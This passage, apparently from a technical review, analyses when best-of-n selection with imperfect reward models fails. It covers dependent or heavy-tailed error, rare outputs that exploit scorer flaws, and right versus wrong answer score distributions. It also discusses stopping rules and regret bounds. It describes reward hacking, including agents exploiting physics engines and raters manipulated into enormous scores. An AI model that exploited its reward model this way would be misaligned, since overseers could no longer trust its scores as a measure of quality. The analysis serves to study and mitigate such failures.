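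| Cov(V, X) | Best of 16 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.90 | 2.45 |
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.12 | 1.45 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.5 | −0.62 | −0.89 | −1.15 |

Every distribution in the table is normal. With a covariance of −1, the winner is no better than a random sample for any n, and with −1.5 the winner gets steadily worse as n grows.

Limited resources are one source of negative covariance between error and quality. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* describes a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which people value several things and getting more of one always requires giving something up. An optimizer given an incomplete list of these things sacrifices the ones left out. The commenter objects that in reality some changes improve everything at once. The model fits better when an answer has a length limit, because sentences that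 only raise the score leave less room for sentences that inform the reader.

However, the normal model poorly describes a reward model that works well on most answers. A covariance below −Var(V) means that the score and true quality are negatively correlated overall. In the last row of the table, the score falls by half a unit on average for each additional unit of quality. Anyone who compared scores with quality on a modest sample would notice this. The reviewer was worried about a score that tracks quality in ordinary cases and fails in unusual ones, which requires the relationship between score and quality to change across the range of outputs.

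In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other example, error and quality are dependent. Quality follows an exponential distribution, so its lowest possible value is 0, and the error has a power-law tail. As the score threshold rises, expected quality falls to 0, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter.

A simple example shows the same behavior. Suppose that quality is exponentially distributed with mean 1, and that an answer of quality v has an error above x with probability x^(−a(1 + v)), for x above 1. Better answers are therefore less likely to have huge errors. At a high threshold t, the average quality of the answers that pass is about 1/(1 + a log t). For a threshold of 100, this is 0.10 if a = 2 and 0.05 if a = 4, so the lighter tail lowers average quality more.

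Here the lighter tail (a = 4) lowers quality faster than the heavier one (a = 2) as the score rises, but not as the number of candidates, n, rises. Scores above 100 take about 100,000 candidates if a = 2, but nearly 2 billion if a = 4. With 2 billion candidates, average quality would be about 0.05 in both cases.

### Rare answers that exploit the scorer

The dependence can also be confined to very few outputs. Suppose ordinary answers have standard normal quality and the reward model scores them without error, but one output in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model and gets a score of 10. An exploit then beats any ordinary answer in practice, and if the pool contains several, selection picks one of them at random.

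A pool of n candidates contains no exploit with probability 0.999^n. In that case the winner is the best of n ordinary answers, and otherwise it is an exploit. So the winner's expected quality is

0.999^n · m(n) + (1 − 0.999^n) · q,

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws and q is the average quality of the exploits.

| Average quality of exploits | Best of 16 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 | Best of 5,000 |
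| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.75 | 2.36 | 1.82 | 1.02 |
| 0 | 1.74 | 2.27 | 1.19 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 1.71 | 2.08 | −0.07 | −1.96 |

The middle row has the rise and fall that heavy-tailed error produces, although no score in this example is extremely large. The winner ends up no better than random only because the exploits happen to be average in quality. If they are better than average, some of the gain remains, and if they are worse, selection does harm. In a comment on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a coauthor of the theorems wrote that expected utility depends mostly on how good the outcomes with extremely high error are.

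The size of the error matters less than its relation to quality. Suppose that exploits also have standard normal quality, but the flaw adds 10 to the score an answer deserves instead of setting the score to 10. The error is then independent of quality and just as large. With 5,000 candidates, the pool contains about five exploits, and best-of-n selects the best of them. The selected answer's expected quality is about 1.1 instead of 0.02, and it rises as the number of exploits grows.

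Real exploits may well combine large errors with low quality. Kwa notes that agents in simulated worlds often exploit the physics engine to reach values thousands of times above normal, and that a person or model rating on an unbounded scale could perhaps be manipulated into writing down an enormous number. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a milder version of this problem caused quality to fall in Gao's experiments, where outputs selected for high error may have features that people dislike. They suggest looking for reward models whose errors are unrelated to human preferences, so that very high scores would not be associated with worse answers.

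The weakness of the dependence argument is that it is compatible with any result. A reader of Kwa's post concluded that without independence one can predict effectively nothing, since the outcome might be catastrophic, harmless or even better than expected. The tail theorems do make a prediction, but they rely on an assumption that their authors doubt. Making a prediction from dependence requires finding out what the highest-scoring answers are like.

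### What a high correlation can rule out

In the exploit example, the correlation between score and quality is about 0.95 when exploits are of average quality, and about 0.93 when their quality is −2. Selection still fails there with thousands of candidates, but a high correlation limits the damage when there are few.

A later comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* cites a theorem by Cassidy Laidlaw that bounds the gap between the proxy and the true reward, given a minimum correlation between them and a maximum chi-squared divergence from the reference model. This divergence measures how unevenly a procedure favours some outputs over others, compared with drawing at random. For best-of-n with continuous scores, it is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1).

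The same idea gives an exact worst case for best-of-n when scores are normally distributed. Measure score and quality in standard deviations from their means, and let ρ be their correlation. The part of quality that the correlation leaves open can then reduce the winner's expected quality to

ρ · m(n) − √(1 − ρ²) · √((n − 1)²/(2n − 1) − m(n)²),

but no further, whatever the dependence.

At a correlation of 0.9, the candidate selected from 16 is at least 0.70 standard deviations better than a random draw. With 100 candidates, it can be as much as 0.60 standard deviations worse. Improvement is no longer guaranteed beyond roughly 55 candidates, or beyond five if the correlation is 0.5.

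These worst cases require a relationship between score and quality designed to make best-of-n perform badly at one particular n, so real reward models should usually do better. But the limit applies without any assumption about independence or the tail of the error. Using it requires the correlation measured on answers to a single prompt, because best-of-n chooses among those answers. A correlation measured across many prompts may partly reflect that some prompts are easier than others.

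### Candidates that are harder to score than others

Selection can also fail when the error is independent of quality but some candidates have much noisier scores than others. *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2026) studies a choice among n boxes, each with a hidden reward. The rewards are nonnegative and drawn independently from one unknown distribution. The chooser sees an estimate of each reward with independent normal noise and knows the standard deviation of each box's noise.

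The box with the highest estimate is the best choice when all boxes have the same noise, but it can be a very bad one when the noise is unequal. For any reward distribution, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues construct a case in which choosing the highest estimate yields at most four times the average reward, while the best policy yields at least half the expected maximum. For some distributions, the expected maximum is larger than the average by a factor proportional to n, so the loss can grow without limit as n increases.

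In their construction, the estimates are very noisy for a number of boxes proportional to log n and exact for the rest. The highest estimate almost always belongs to a noisy box, and which one depends on the noise. The same thing happens when quality is normally distributed. If 5 of 100 candidates have noise with a standard deviation 20 times that of quality and the other 95 have none, the top scorer's expected quality is about 0.2 standard deviations above average. If the chooser discards the five noisy candidates first, the expected quality is about 2.5 standard deviations above average.

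The equal-noise result depends on the noise being normal. In a footnote, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues consider a reward of −1 or 1 with noise of −10 or 10. A box with an estimate of 9 must have a reward of −1, and a box with an estimate of −9 must have a reward of 1. The box with the higher estimate is then the worse one, even though the noise is bounded and independent of the reward.

In best-of-n, unlike with the boxes, a reward model usually gives only a score and no noise level. If nobody knows which candidates are noisy, the different noise levels merge into one error distribution, as in Neyman's example of medical trials. If the noise levels are known, a natural remedy is to subtract from each score a penalty proportional to its noise. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues prove that this can also fail badly, because no single penalty rate suits boxes with very different amounts of noise.

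They propose a different policy: choose a random fraction between 0 and 1, keep that fraction of the boxes with the least noise, and take the highest estimate among them. If half of the boxes have sufficiently low noise, this policy achieves at least 1/80 of the expected maximum, for any number of boxes. That guarantee is low, but the policy requires knowing only how the boxes rank by noise. For best-of-n, this would mean knowing only which answers are harder to score than others.

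## When right and wrong answers compete for the top score

In mathematics and programming, an answer is often either right or wrong. The score distributions of the right and wrong answers then describe how a reward model performs on a prompt. Yano and colleagues base their theory on these two distributions, so they don't have to assume that error is independent of quality. If error is independent of quality, the distributions have the same shape and one is shifted relative to the other. Any dependence appears as a difference in shape.

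Let p be the probability that a single candidate is right. Best-of-n returns a right answer exactly when the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact probability of this for continuous scores:

accuracy = n · p · E[H(Y)^(n−1)],

where Y is the score of a random right answer and H(y) is the probability that a random candidate scores below y. Each of the n candidates is right with probability p, and it wins if the other n − 1 all score lower.

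As n grows, the winner's score moves to the top of the range, so accuracy depends on the share of right answers among those with top scores. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer with score s is right are p/(1 − p) times the ratio of the score density for right answers to the density for wrong answers at s. Iyengar proves that if the share of right answers approaches a limit as the score nears the top of the range, accuracy converges to the same limit.

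### Three limits and four patterns

A pool of n candidates contains about np right answers and n(1 − p) wrong ones. Yano and colleagues apply the extreme-value theorem to each group. The highest score in a group has a typical height, which depends on the group's size, and some scatter around it. They compare the gap between the two heights with the larger of the two scatters:

- If the right answers' maximum pulls ahead by ever more multiples of the scatter, accuracy goes to 1.
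- If the wrong answers' maximum pulls ahead in this way, accuracy goes to 0.
- If the gap stays in proportion to the scatter, chance continues to play a part, and accuracy usually settles somewhere in between.

Accuracy can rise or fall as n goes from 1 to 2, whether its limit is 1 or 0. If q is the probability that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one, best-of-2 has accuracy p + p(1 − p)(2q − 1), so the second candidate helps exactly when q is above one half. An initial rise or fall can occur with either limit, which gives four patterns. The last column of the table shows when each occurs if right and wrong answers both have normally distributed scores.

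| From one candidate to two | Limit | Typical pattern | Condition for normal scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy rises | 1 | Steady improvement | Right answers have the higher mean and the larger spread |
| Accuracy falls | 1 | Decline, then recovery | Wrong answers have the higher mean, right answers the larger spread |
| Accuracy rises | 0 | Improvement, then decline | Right answers have the higher mean, wrong answers the larger spread |
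| Accuracy falls | 0 | Steady decline | Wrong answers have the higher mean and the larger spread |

Yano and colleagues call the third pattern reward hacking. When the scores of right and wrong answers are both normally distributed, accuracy changes direction at most once as n grows. Gui and colleagues proved that accuracy, as a function of n, never has more turning points than the share of right answers has as a function of score, and for two normal distributions that share has at most one. For other distributions, accuracy could change direction more often than in the table.

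The first and third patterns start the same way, so a test with a few candidates can't tell them apart. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *ROC-N-Reroll* that accuracy with few samples generally can't be used to predict accuracy with many. They studied the verifier's ROC curve, which plots the share of right answers scoring above each threshold against the share of wrong ones.

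### The turnover for normal scores

Suppose right answers have mean score μc and standard deviation σc, and wrong answers have μw and σw. The highest of m normal draws is roughly the mean plus √(2 log m) standard deviations. For large n, log(np) and log(n(1 − p)) are both close to log n, so the two maxima are level when

μc + σc·√(2 log n) = μw + σw·√(2 log n).

Solving for the square root gives √(2 log n) = (μc − μw)/(σw − σc). Squaring both sides, halving and exponentiating gives Yano and colleagues' turnover:

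n* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) ).

Right answers have a higher mean score, which gives them a fixed advantage, but wrong answers have a larger spread, which gives them an advantage that grows with n and eventually exceeds it. The turnover point n* can be very large because it grows exponentially with the square of the ratio of the difference in means to the difference in spreads. If the means differ by 1, n* is about 7 candidates when the spreads differ by 0.5, about 3,000 when they differ by 0.25, and about 270,000 when they differ by 0.2. A user who wants to rely on n* must know both spreads very accurately.

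Yano and colleagues say that n* marks where the wrong answers' maximum score catches up with the right answers' maximum, and that it isn't the exact best number of candidates. The exact formula for accuracy shows how far n* can be from that best number. In the next table, half of all candidates are right, right answers have mean score 1 and standard deviation 1, and wrong answers have mean score 0.

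| Standard deviation of wrong answers' scores | n* | Best of 16 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 | Best of 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None | 86% | 94% | 97% | 98% |
| 1.25 | About 3,000 | 74% | 73% | 67% | 58% |
| 1.5 | About 7 | 61% | 45% | 21% | 6% |

In the last row, accuracy peaks at about five candidates, close to n*. In the middle row, it peaks at around 30, a hundredth of n*, and falls from 74% to 63% by 3,000 candidates. The decline starts early because higher scores begin to make a right answer less likely long before most top scorers are wrong. In the middle row, the share of right answers is greatest at a score of 2.8, which one candidate in 40 exceeds.

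Yano and colleagues ran their own simulations with normal scores and values of p from 0.05 to 0.5. They observed all four patterns and report that n* agreed well with the observed peak. The table suggests that this agreement depends on the peak coming early.

### Where "no better than random" fits in

If error is independent of quality, as the heavy-tail argument assumes, right answers score higher by a fixed amount δ and all answers share one error distribution. By Gui and colleagues' classification of errors, accuracy then goes to 1 for normal error and back to p for power-law error. For exponential error of rate λ, it goes to

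p·e^(λδ) / (p·e^(λδ) + 1 − p).

Yano and colleagues' approach gives the same results. For exponential error, the scatter of the highest score among right answers and of the highest among wrong answers stays the same as n grows, and so does the gap between their typical values. The difference between the two maxima then follows a logistic distribution, which gives the formula above. For power-law error, the scatter grows like n^(1/a) while δ stays fixed. δ eventually becomes negligible by comparison, and the chance that a right answer has the top score approaches the proportion of right answers in the pool.

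Of these three cases, only power-law error reduces the top scorer's accuracy to that of a random pick. When wrong answers have the larger spread, accuracy goes to 0, even though every score is normally distributed and right answers score higher on average.

Yano and colleagues remark that the in-between regime needs right and wrong answers to have exactly the same score distribution, and should therefore be very rare in practice. This is true for normal scores. For exponential tails, though, it is enough that both groups have the same rate, and for power laws that both have the same exponent. In either case the two distributions can differ in other ways. Suppose the upper tails are c_c·x^(−a) for right answers and c_w·x^(−a) for wrong ones. Accuracy then goes to

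p·c_c / (p·c_c + (1 − p)·c_w).

If the exponent is 2 and wrong answers have errors twice as large, c_w is four times c_c. The next table compares this case with the others when 30% of candidates are right.

| Scores | Limiting accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Normal with equal spread, right answers higher by δ | 100% |
| Exponential error, right answers higher by δ, with λδ = 2 | 76% |
| Power-law error, right answers higher by δ | 30% |
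| Power-law error with exponent 2, twice as large for wrong answers | 10% |
| Normal, with a larger spread for wrong answers | 0% |

If the two power laws have different exponents, the group with the smaller exponent supplies the top score in the limit of large n. Yano and colleagues point out that accuracy can therefore keep improving even when the overall score distribution is heavy-tailed, provided the right answers account for the tail. Gui and colleagues give a general order for explaining an extreme score: the heaviest tail first, then the largest spread, and the difference in quality only when both are equal.

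Accuracy also usually converges to a value between 0 and 100% when a verifier can only accept or reject, as a set of unit tests does. All accepted answers tie for the top score. If a share p of sampled answers is right, the tests accept a share t of right answers and f of wrong ones, and the user gets a random accepted answer, accuracy rises with n towards p·t/(p·t + (1 − p)·f) and never falls. With p = 30%, t = 95% and f = 10%, the ceiling is 80%. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had already shown in *Inference Scaling FLaws* that wrong programs which pass the tests limit the accuracy of repeated sampling at any budget. A reward model whose scores bunch together at a maximum value behaves similarly. Iyengar showed that when scores are sorted into bins, accuracy converges to the share of right answers in the top bin.

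### How quickly accuracy approaches 100%

A selector that always recognized a right answer would fail only when the pool contained no right answers, which has probability (1 − p)^n. If half of all candidates are right, this probability is one in 65,536 for 16 candidates. The best row in the earlier table for normal scores still has a failure rate of 14% with 16 candidates and about 2% with 10,000.

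Yano and colleagues prove that failures decline much more slowly with an imperfect reward model, typically as a power of n instead of exponentially. When scores are normally distributed and right answers have the larger spread (r = σc/σw > 1), the extreme-value approximation in their main text gives failures proportional to n^(−2(r − 1)), apart from factors that change more slowly. An exact calculation in their appendix replaces 2(r − 1) with r² − 1. For r = 1.5, this raises the exponent from 1 to 1.25, so a hundredfold increase in candidates cuts failures by a factor of about 300 instead of 100.

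If the spreads are equal, r² − 1 is zero and only the slower factors remain. Gui and colleagues show that the failure rate is then roughly exp(−δ·√(2 log n)/σ), where σ is the shared standard deviation. This rate falls more slowly than any power of n.

When scores follow power laws, the failure rate also falls polynomially in the number of candidates, n. If right answers have exponent a_c and wrong answers have a larger exponent a_w, the failure rate falls like n^(−(a_w/a_c − 1)). With exponents of 2 and 3, halving the failure rate takes four times as many candidates. A similar law holds when both groups' scores have the same finite maximum, with a rate that depends on how densely each group's scores cluster near it.

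An imperfect reward model can match the exponential speed if some right answers score higher than any wrong answer can. If these make up a share ε of the right answers, the failure rate is at most (1 − pε)^n, however poorly the model ranks the remaining answers. Conversely, if some wrong answers outscore every right one, accuracy falls to 0 exponentially fast.

### The scores of six reward models

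To see which pattern occurs in practice, Yano and colleagues used a public collection of 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. The problems come from MATH (competition mathematics), GSM8K (school word problems), MiniF2F (formal proofs) and CodeContests (programming). Six reward models scored the responses: four from the Skywork series, the Allen Institute's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, and RAMO-Llama3.1-8B. For each n, Yano and colleagues drew n of the 10,000 responses, kept the one with the highest score, and averaged the results over 1,000 repetitions.

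Yano and colleagues used the Anderson–Darling test, which checks whether data could plausibly come from a given distribution, on the scores of MATH answers written by Pythia-12B, an older open model. With the Skywork reward model based on Qwen3-8B, the right answers' scores were consistent with a normal distribution on 41% of problems, but the wrong answers' scores were on only 9%. For the skew-normal, a lopsided version of the normal, the figures were 56% and 41%. Student's t, which is symmetric but allows heavier tails, fit barely better than the normal. Yano and colleagues conclude that the distributions covered by their theory describe real scores reasonably well. That is fair for the broad theory, but the turnover formula requires normal scores, and this reward model's scores for wrong answers were usually not normal. Lopsidedness seems to explain the poor fit better than heavy tails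 do.

Yano and colleagues also report the mean and variance of the scores from six reward models on three combinations of benchmark and language model, or 18 settings in all. Right answers had the higher mean in every setting, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. Both exceptions involved the Skywork model based on Qwen3-4B. The difference in variance was often large on GSM8K. With the Qwen3-8B reward model, for example, the variance was 7.5 for wrong answers and 2.2 for right ones. The difference was small with Pythia-12B, where the same reward model had variances of 20 and 19.

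Individual problems show a similar pattern. In 71% of cases, right answers had the higher mean score and wrong answers had the larger spread, so if scores are normally distributed, accuracy improves and then declines as n grows. The published percentages imply that accuracy would improve steadily in about 18% of cases, decline steadily in 10%, and decline and then recover in 1%.

*UniScale* (2026) describes a similar difference in another verifier's scores. From an analysis of 105,840 samples, it attributes the scores of wrong answers to random scatter caused by uncertainty rather than a systematic tendency to score them highly. A random right answer outscored a random wrong one about 81% of the time. *UniScale* takes this as evidence that the score is reliable for selection. The result is encouraging for a small pool of answers, but if scatter gives the wrong answers a wider upper tail,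 some of them will eventually outscore every right answer as the pool grows.

Overall accuracy kept rising at large n, even though 71% of cases were headed for an accuracy of 0. For the four reward models with published figures, it rose from 32–33% with 32 candidates to 34–39% with 8,192, a gain of about 3 to 6 percentage points for 256 times as much computation.

The decline is hard to see in the average for at least two reasons. One is that the turnover can come very late. Putting the published means and variances for the Qwen3-8B reward model into the formula gives a turnover at roughly 100 candidates on GSM8K, but at tens of thousands on MATH problems answered by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With Pythia-12B, where the spreads are almost equal, the turnover is beyond any feasible number. These are averages, so individual problems will differ widely.

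The other reason is that variance depends on low scores as much as high ones, while best-of-n depends only on high ones. On GSM8K, the wrong answers' scores had a longer tail on the low side for all six reward models. Part of their extra variance therefore comes from very low scores, which do no harm. A larger variance is a worse sign with Pythia-12B, where the wrong answers' scores had the longer tail on the high side for four of the six reward models.

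The average also combines problems with different patterns. If accuracy goes to 1 on some problems and to 0 on the rest, the average levels off at the share of problems where accuracy goes to 1. A plateau on a benchmark is therefore no evidence that any single problem is in the in-between regime.

Yano and colleagues report the cases where reward hacking occurred separately. For the Skywork model based on Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy in these cases was about 16% from 32 up to 512 candidates, then fell to 13% at 2,048 and 4% at 8,192. Accuracy was also steady with the other Skywork models for the first few hundred candidates. With the Allen Institute's model, accuracy declined from 19% at 32 candidates to 17% at 512, then fell to 6%. Even in these cases, accuracy drops little at the pool sizes people commonly use.

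### Stopping before the turnover

The turnover formula needs the means and spreads for right and wrong answers, but a user who knew which answers were right wouldn't need a reward model. Yano and colleagues therefore estimate these numbers from the scores alone, while the candidates are still being generated:

1. Draw at least 32 candidates and score them.
2. Fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores seen so far.
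3. Treat the component with the higher mean as the right answers and the other as the wrong answers.
4. If the lower component has the larger spread and the estimated n* is no greater than the number of candidates drawn, stop and return the top scorer. Otherwise draw another candidate and repeat.

The rule needs no labelled answers and saves the compute needed to generate and score the candidates it skips. This table shows the results with a maximum of 8,192 candidates. "Declining cases" are those where reward hacking occurred.

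| Reward model | All cases, no stopping | All cases, with the rule | Declining cases, no stopping | Declining cases, with the rule | Cost saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 28% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 34.3% | 35.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32% |

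The rule's main benefit is that it saves compute, since overall accuracy hardly changes for the Skywork models. In the cases where accuracy declines, the rule prevents only part of the loss. For the Qwen3-1.7B model, accuracy in this group ends at 7.9% with the rule, about half its level at 256 candidates. We would expect the rule to stop late if n* often comes well after the peak, as it did in the example with normal scores. Limiting every problem to 256 candidates would have avoided this loss but lowered overall accuracy by about two percentage points.

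Yano and colleagues also compared their rule with five versions of a stopping rule by Kalayci and colleagues, using the same average number of candidates per problem. The methods performed almost equally at 32 candidates. At 1,024, Yano and colleagues' rule reached 33.9%, while the versions with a result at that number reached 31.5–32.2%.

The rule's weak point is its assumption that the component with the higher mean score contains the right answers. In 11% of cases the wrong answers had the higher mean, so the rule mislabels the two groups. If the wrong answers also have the larger spread, the rule never stops, even though accuracy falls from the start. If the right answers have the larger spread, the rule may stop during the initial decline and miss the later recovery. Only this second error can make the rule do worse than ordinary best-of-n, and its conditions held in just 1.4% of cases.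 Requiring the means to differ by at least 1 before stopping would reduce this to 0.4%, but it would also reduce the share of cases where stopping might help from 71% to 57%.

Yano and colleagues calculated these percentages from the true labels, so they show how often the wrong answers have the higher mean, but not whether the fitted components correspond to right and wrong answers. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) also models the scores for a prompt as a mixture of two normal distributions and presents evidence that this is reasonable. But a mixture can fit well even when its components are, say, long and short answers, or two common mistakes. Such a mismatch is most likely on hard problems. If only one candidate in 100 is right, a pool of 32 usually contains no right answer, and both components then describe wrong ones.

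## The case for limiting the number of candidates or softening the selection

The limits in the previous sections apply as n goes to infinity, but whoever runs best-of-n chooses how many candidates to draw and how strongly to favor those with high scores. Most researchers who study these choices assume that scores and quality are bounded, which rules out power-law tails.

### How much error n candidates can let in

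Best-of-n can return only an output that is among its n candidates. If the reference model produces an output with probability π, the chance that it is among the candidates is at most nπ. Best-of-n therefore raises the probability of any output at most n-fold. Sriraman and Block (2026) use this bound in their proofs in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*.

It follows that the average of any nonnegative quantity is at most n times as large among winners as among random draws. For the squared error, this means

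E[X² of the winner] ≤ n · E[X²].

The square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, so

E[|X| of the winner] ≤ √n · √E[X²].

The last factor is the root-mean-square (RMS) error over everything the reference model produces. Suppose that scores and quality both run from 0 to 1 and that the RMS error is 0.05. The winner's expected error is then at most 0.2 with 16 candidates and 0.5 with 100. With 400 candidates the bound reaches 1, which is already the largest possible error.

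The same reasoning limits how much quality best-of-n loses compared with perfect selection from the same pool. If the winner is worse than the best candidate, the reward model must have scored the winner too high, the best candidate too low, or both. Perfect selection, like best-of-n, raises the probability of any output at most n-fold, so the loss is at most 2√n times the RMS error. The bound holds whether or not error depends on quality.

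Modest errors can bring the winner's expected error close to the bound. Suppose one output in 16 has an error of 0.2 and always outscores the rest, which have no error. The RMS error is then 0.05, and a pool of 16 contains an overrated output 64% of the time, so the winner's expected error is 0.13, compared with a bound of 0.2. If one output in 400 has an error of 1, the RMS error is still 0.05, but the winner's expected error is only 0.04 for a pool of 16 and 0.63 for a pool of 400. For a given RMS error, the most harmful distribution of errors therefore depends on n. If scores have no ties, n/√(2n − 1) can replace the factor √n in the bound, which lowers it from 4 to 2.9 for 16 candidates.

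Heavy-tailed errors enter through the choice of moment. For any p of at least 1,

E[|X| of the winner] ≤ n^(1/p) · (E[|X|^p])^(1/p).

A power law with exponent a has a finite p-th moment only for p below a. When a is 2, the RMS error is infinite, so the √n bound is useless, but any p below 2 still gives a finite bound. Choosing p just below a gives a bound that grows only slightly faster than n^(1/a), the rate at which the largest of n such errors grows.

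Light-tailed errors have finite moments of every order, so a larger p gives a much tighter bound when n is large. For exponential error with mean 1 and 1,000 candidates, the bound is 45 with p = 2 and 8.9 with p = 8, while the largest error averages 7.5. The tail therefore matters at finite n too, because it determines how fast the possible damage grows with n. But a heavy-tailed error with a small RMS can do little harm when there are few candidates.

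### Coverage and the best number of candidates

Too few candidates also lower quality, because the pool may contain no good answer. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, combine the two effects in one bound on regret. For a fixed prompt, regret is the expected true quality of a comparator, a hypothetical model that gives better answers, minus that of best-of-n.

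How hard it is to match the comparator depends on coverage, meaning how readily the reference model produces the comparator's answers. Huang and colleagues measure it by

C = the average, over the comparator's answers y, of (comparator's probability of y) / (reference model's probability of y).

If the comparator picks at random from the best 5% of the reference model's outputs, it is 20 times as likely as the reference model to produce each of those outputs, so C is 20. A larger C means worse coverage.

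Let ε be the RMS error, and let quality run from 0 to 1. Apart from constants and logarithms, the regret of best-of-n is at most

C/n + √n · ε.

The first term falls as n grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer as good as the comparator's. The second is the earlier error bound. The two terms balance when n is about (C/ε)^(2/3), which makes each about (C·ε²)^(1/3). For example, with C = 20 and ε = 0.02, both terms are 0.2 at 100 candidates.

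Huang and colleagues also prove that no method that only samples and scores responses can guarantee regret much below √C · ε, which is 0.09 in this example. The relative gap widens as reward models improve, because an eightfold reduction in RMS error lowers this minimum eightfold but the best-of-n bound only fourfold. This weakness is inherent to best-of-n, since a matching lower bound establishes that for every n there is a case in which its regret is of order ε^(2/3).

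A comparator's advantage may come from excellent answers that the reference model very rarely produces, and finding them takes a large n. But every increase in n also raises the limit on how far selection can favour the reward model's mistakes.

Best-of-n does come close to the optimum when the comparator doesn't raise the probability of any single output by much more than it raises the probability of its answers on average. This holds naturally in right-or-wrong tasks, where a comparator that picks at random among the right answers raises the probability of each by the same factor, 1/p, where p is the share of right answers. It fails for a comparator that gives an ordinary answer 99% of the time and otherwise one from the best ten-thousandth. Its C is only about 2, but it makes those top answers about 101 times as likely, and Huang and colleagues' stronger guarantee for best-of-n depends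 on this largest factor.

All of these are worst-case results, and the best n depends on C and ε, which a user rarely knows for a given prompt. These results explain why a finite n can be best, but they don't predict which n that will be.

### Judging by win rate

Adam Block, a coauthor of that analysis, came to a more favourable view of best-of-n a year later. Sriraman and Block argue that average quality on a numerical scale means little for tasks such as dialogue and creative writing, where people compare answers in pairs. They judge a method by its win rate, the probability that its answer beats a fresh draw from the reference model, with ties counting half. They measure the reward model's error by the share of pairs it ranks wrongly, e.

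With a well-chosen n, best-of-n achieves the best possible guarantee on win rate, up to a logarithmic factor. The cases where it fails under Huang and colleagues' measure, average quality, involve rare outputs of very high quality. Missing these outputs lowers average quality a lot but barely changes win rate, because good answers and extraordinary ones both win most comparisons. Win rate is an appropriate measure for a chatbot whose users want a better answer than usual, but not for a search for rare breakthroughs.

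Win rate also gives little reason to draw many candidates. With a perfect reward model and no ties in quality, the best of n has a win rate of n/(n + 1), which is 94% for 16 candidates and 99% for 100. The next 900 candidates can therefore add at most one percentage point.

By the n-fold bound, ranking mistakes lower the win rate by at most n · e, so it is at least

n/(n + 1) − n · e.

If the reward model misranks 1% of pairs, this guarantee is highest at nine candidates, where it is 81%. If it misranks more than about 8%, the guarantee never exceeds the 50% of a random draw. Many reward models misrank more pairs than that, including the small one in *OR Else*, which misranked about 40% of its own training pairs. Best-of-n often works well with such models, but Sriraman and Block's theorem doesn't explain why.

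Their analysis also covers comparisons with another model's answers, as in the AlpacaEval benchmark, where the opponent may be GPT-4. The term for ranking mistakes is then multiplied by the largest ratio, over all outputs, of the opponent's probability of producing an output to the reference model's. This ratio could be enormous for long answers from a much stronger model.

### Finding the peak

Khalaf and colleagues look for the best n from data. They replace each score by its quantile q, the share of the reference model's outputs that score lower. If m(q) is the average true quality of outputs at quantile q, the winner's expected quality is

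∫ n · q^(n−1) · m(q) dq, taken from 0 to 1.

Their Theorem 1 states that if true quality is bounded, its expected value either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. They call this result the inevitability of reward hacking, although it also allows steady improvement.

The theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose that m(q) = 0.36q − 0.64q² + q³/3. Expected quality then rises from 0.0500 for a single draw to 0.0533 for the best of two, falls to 0.0503 for the best of ten, and climbs back towards 0.0533 as n grows. The differences are small, but expected quality changes direction twice. The conclusion does hold if m(q) itself changes direction at most once, by the turning-point rule that Gui and colleagues proved for accuracy. Many reward models plausibly meet this condition, but it has to be checked.

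Khalaf and colleagues' tuning method, HedgeTune, looks for the n at which the derivative of expected quality is zero:

∫ m(q) · (1 + n · log q) · q^(n−1) dq = 0.

The factor 1 + n · log q is positive only for q above e^(−1/n), which is the top 6% of outputs for n = 16 and the top 1% for n = 100. Raising n shifts probability from outputs below this threshold to outputs above it, so it helps only while those above are better, on a suitably weighted average, than those below.

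HedgeTune needs true-quality scores for a sample of outputs, perhaps from a stronger model that is too expensive for everyday use, while Yano and colleagues' stopping rule needs only the reward model's scores. Anyone with enough true-quality scores could also estimate the whole curve and find its peak, and Khalaf and colleagues note that an ordinary parameter search can find a good setting.

In one test, 60,000 responses to a single prompt had scores equal to their true quality except at the top, where higher scores meant lower quality. Even when this reversal affected only the top 5%, a well-tuned softer selection rule gave about 10% higher expected quality than best-of-n when there were roughly 50 or more candidates. That threshold makes sense because a pool of 50 has a 92% chance of containing at least one of the reversed responses.

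In another test, Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models, with 44 million parameters, on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model, AlpacaRM, whose scores they also treated as the true quality. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. Each small model then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. When quality rose and then fell as n increased, they could find the peak by tuning n, but when the small model conflicted with AlpacaRM from the start, the best choice was not to select at all.

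### Softer ways to choose

A user can also draw many candidates without always taking the highest-scoring one, as an alternative to limiting n. Soft best-of-n chooses candidate i with probability proportional to e^(k·Uᵢ), where Uᵢ is its score. With k = 0 the choice is random, and as k grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n.

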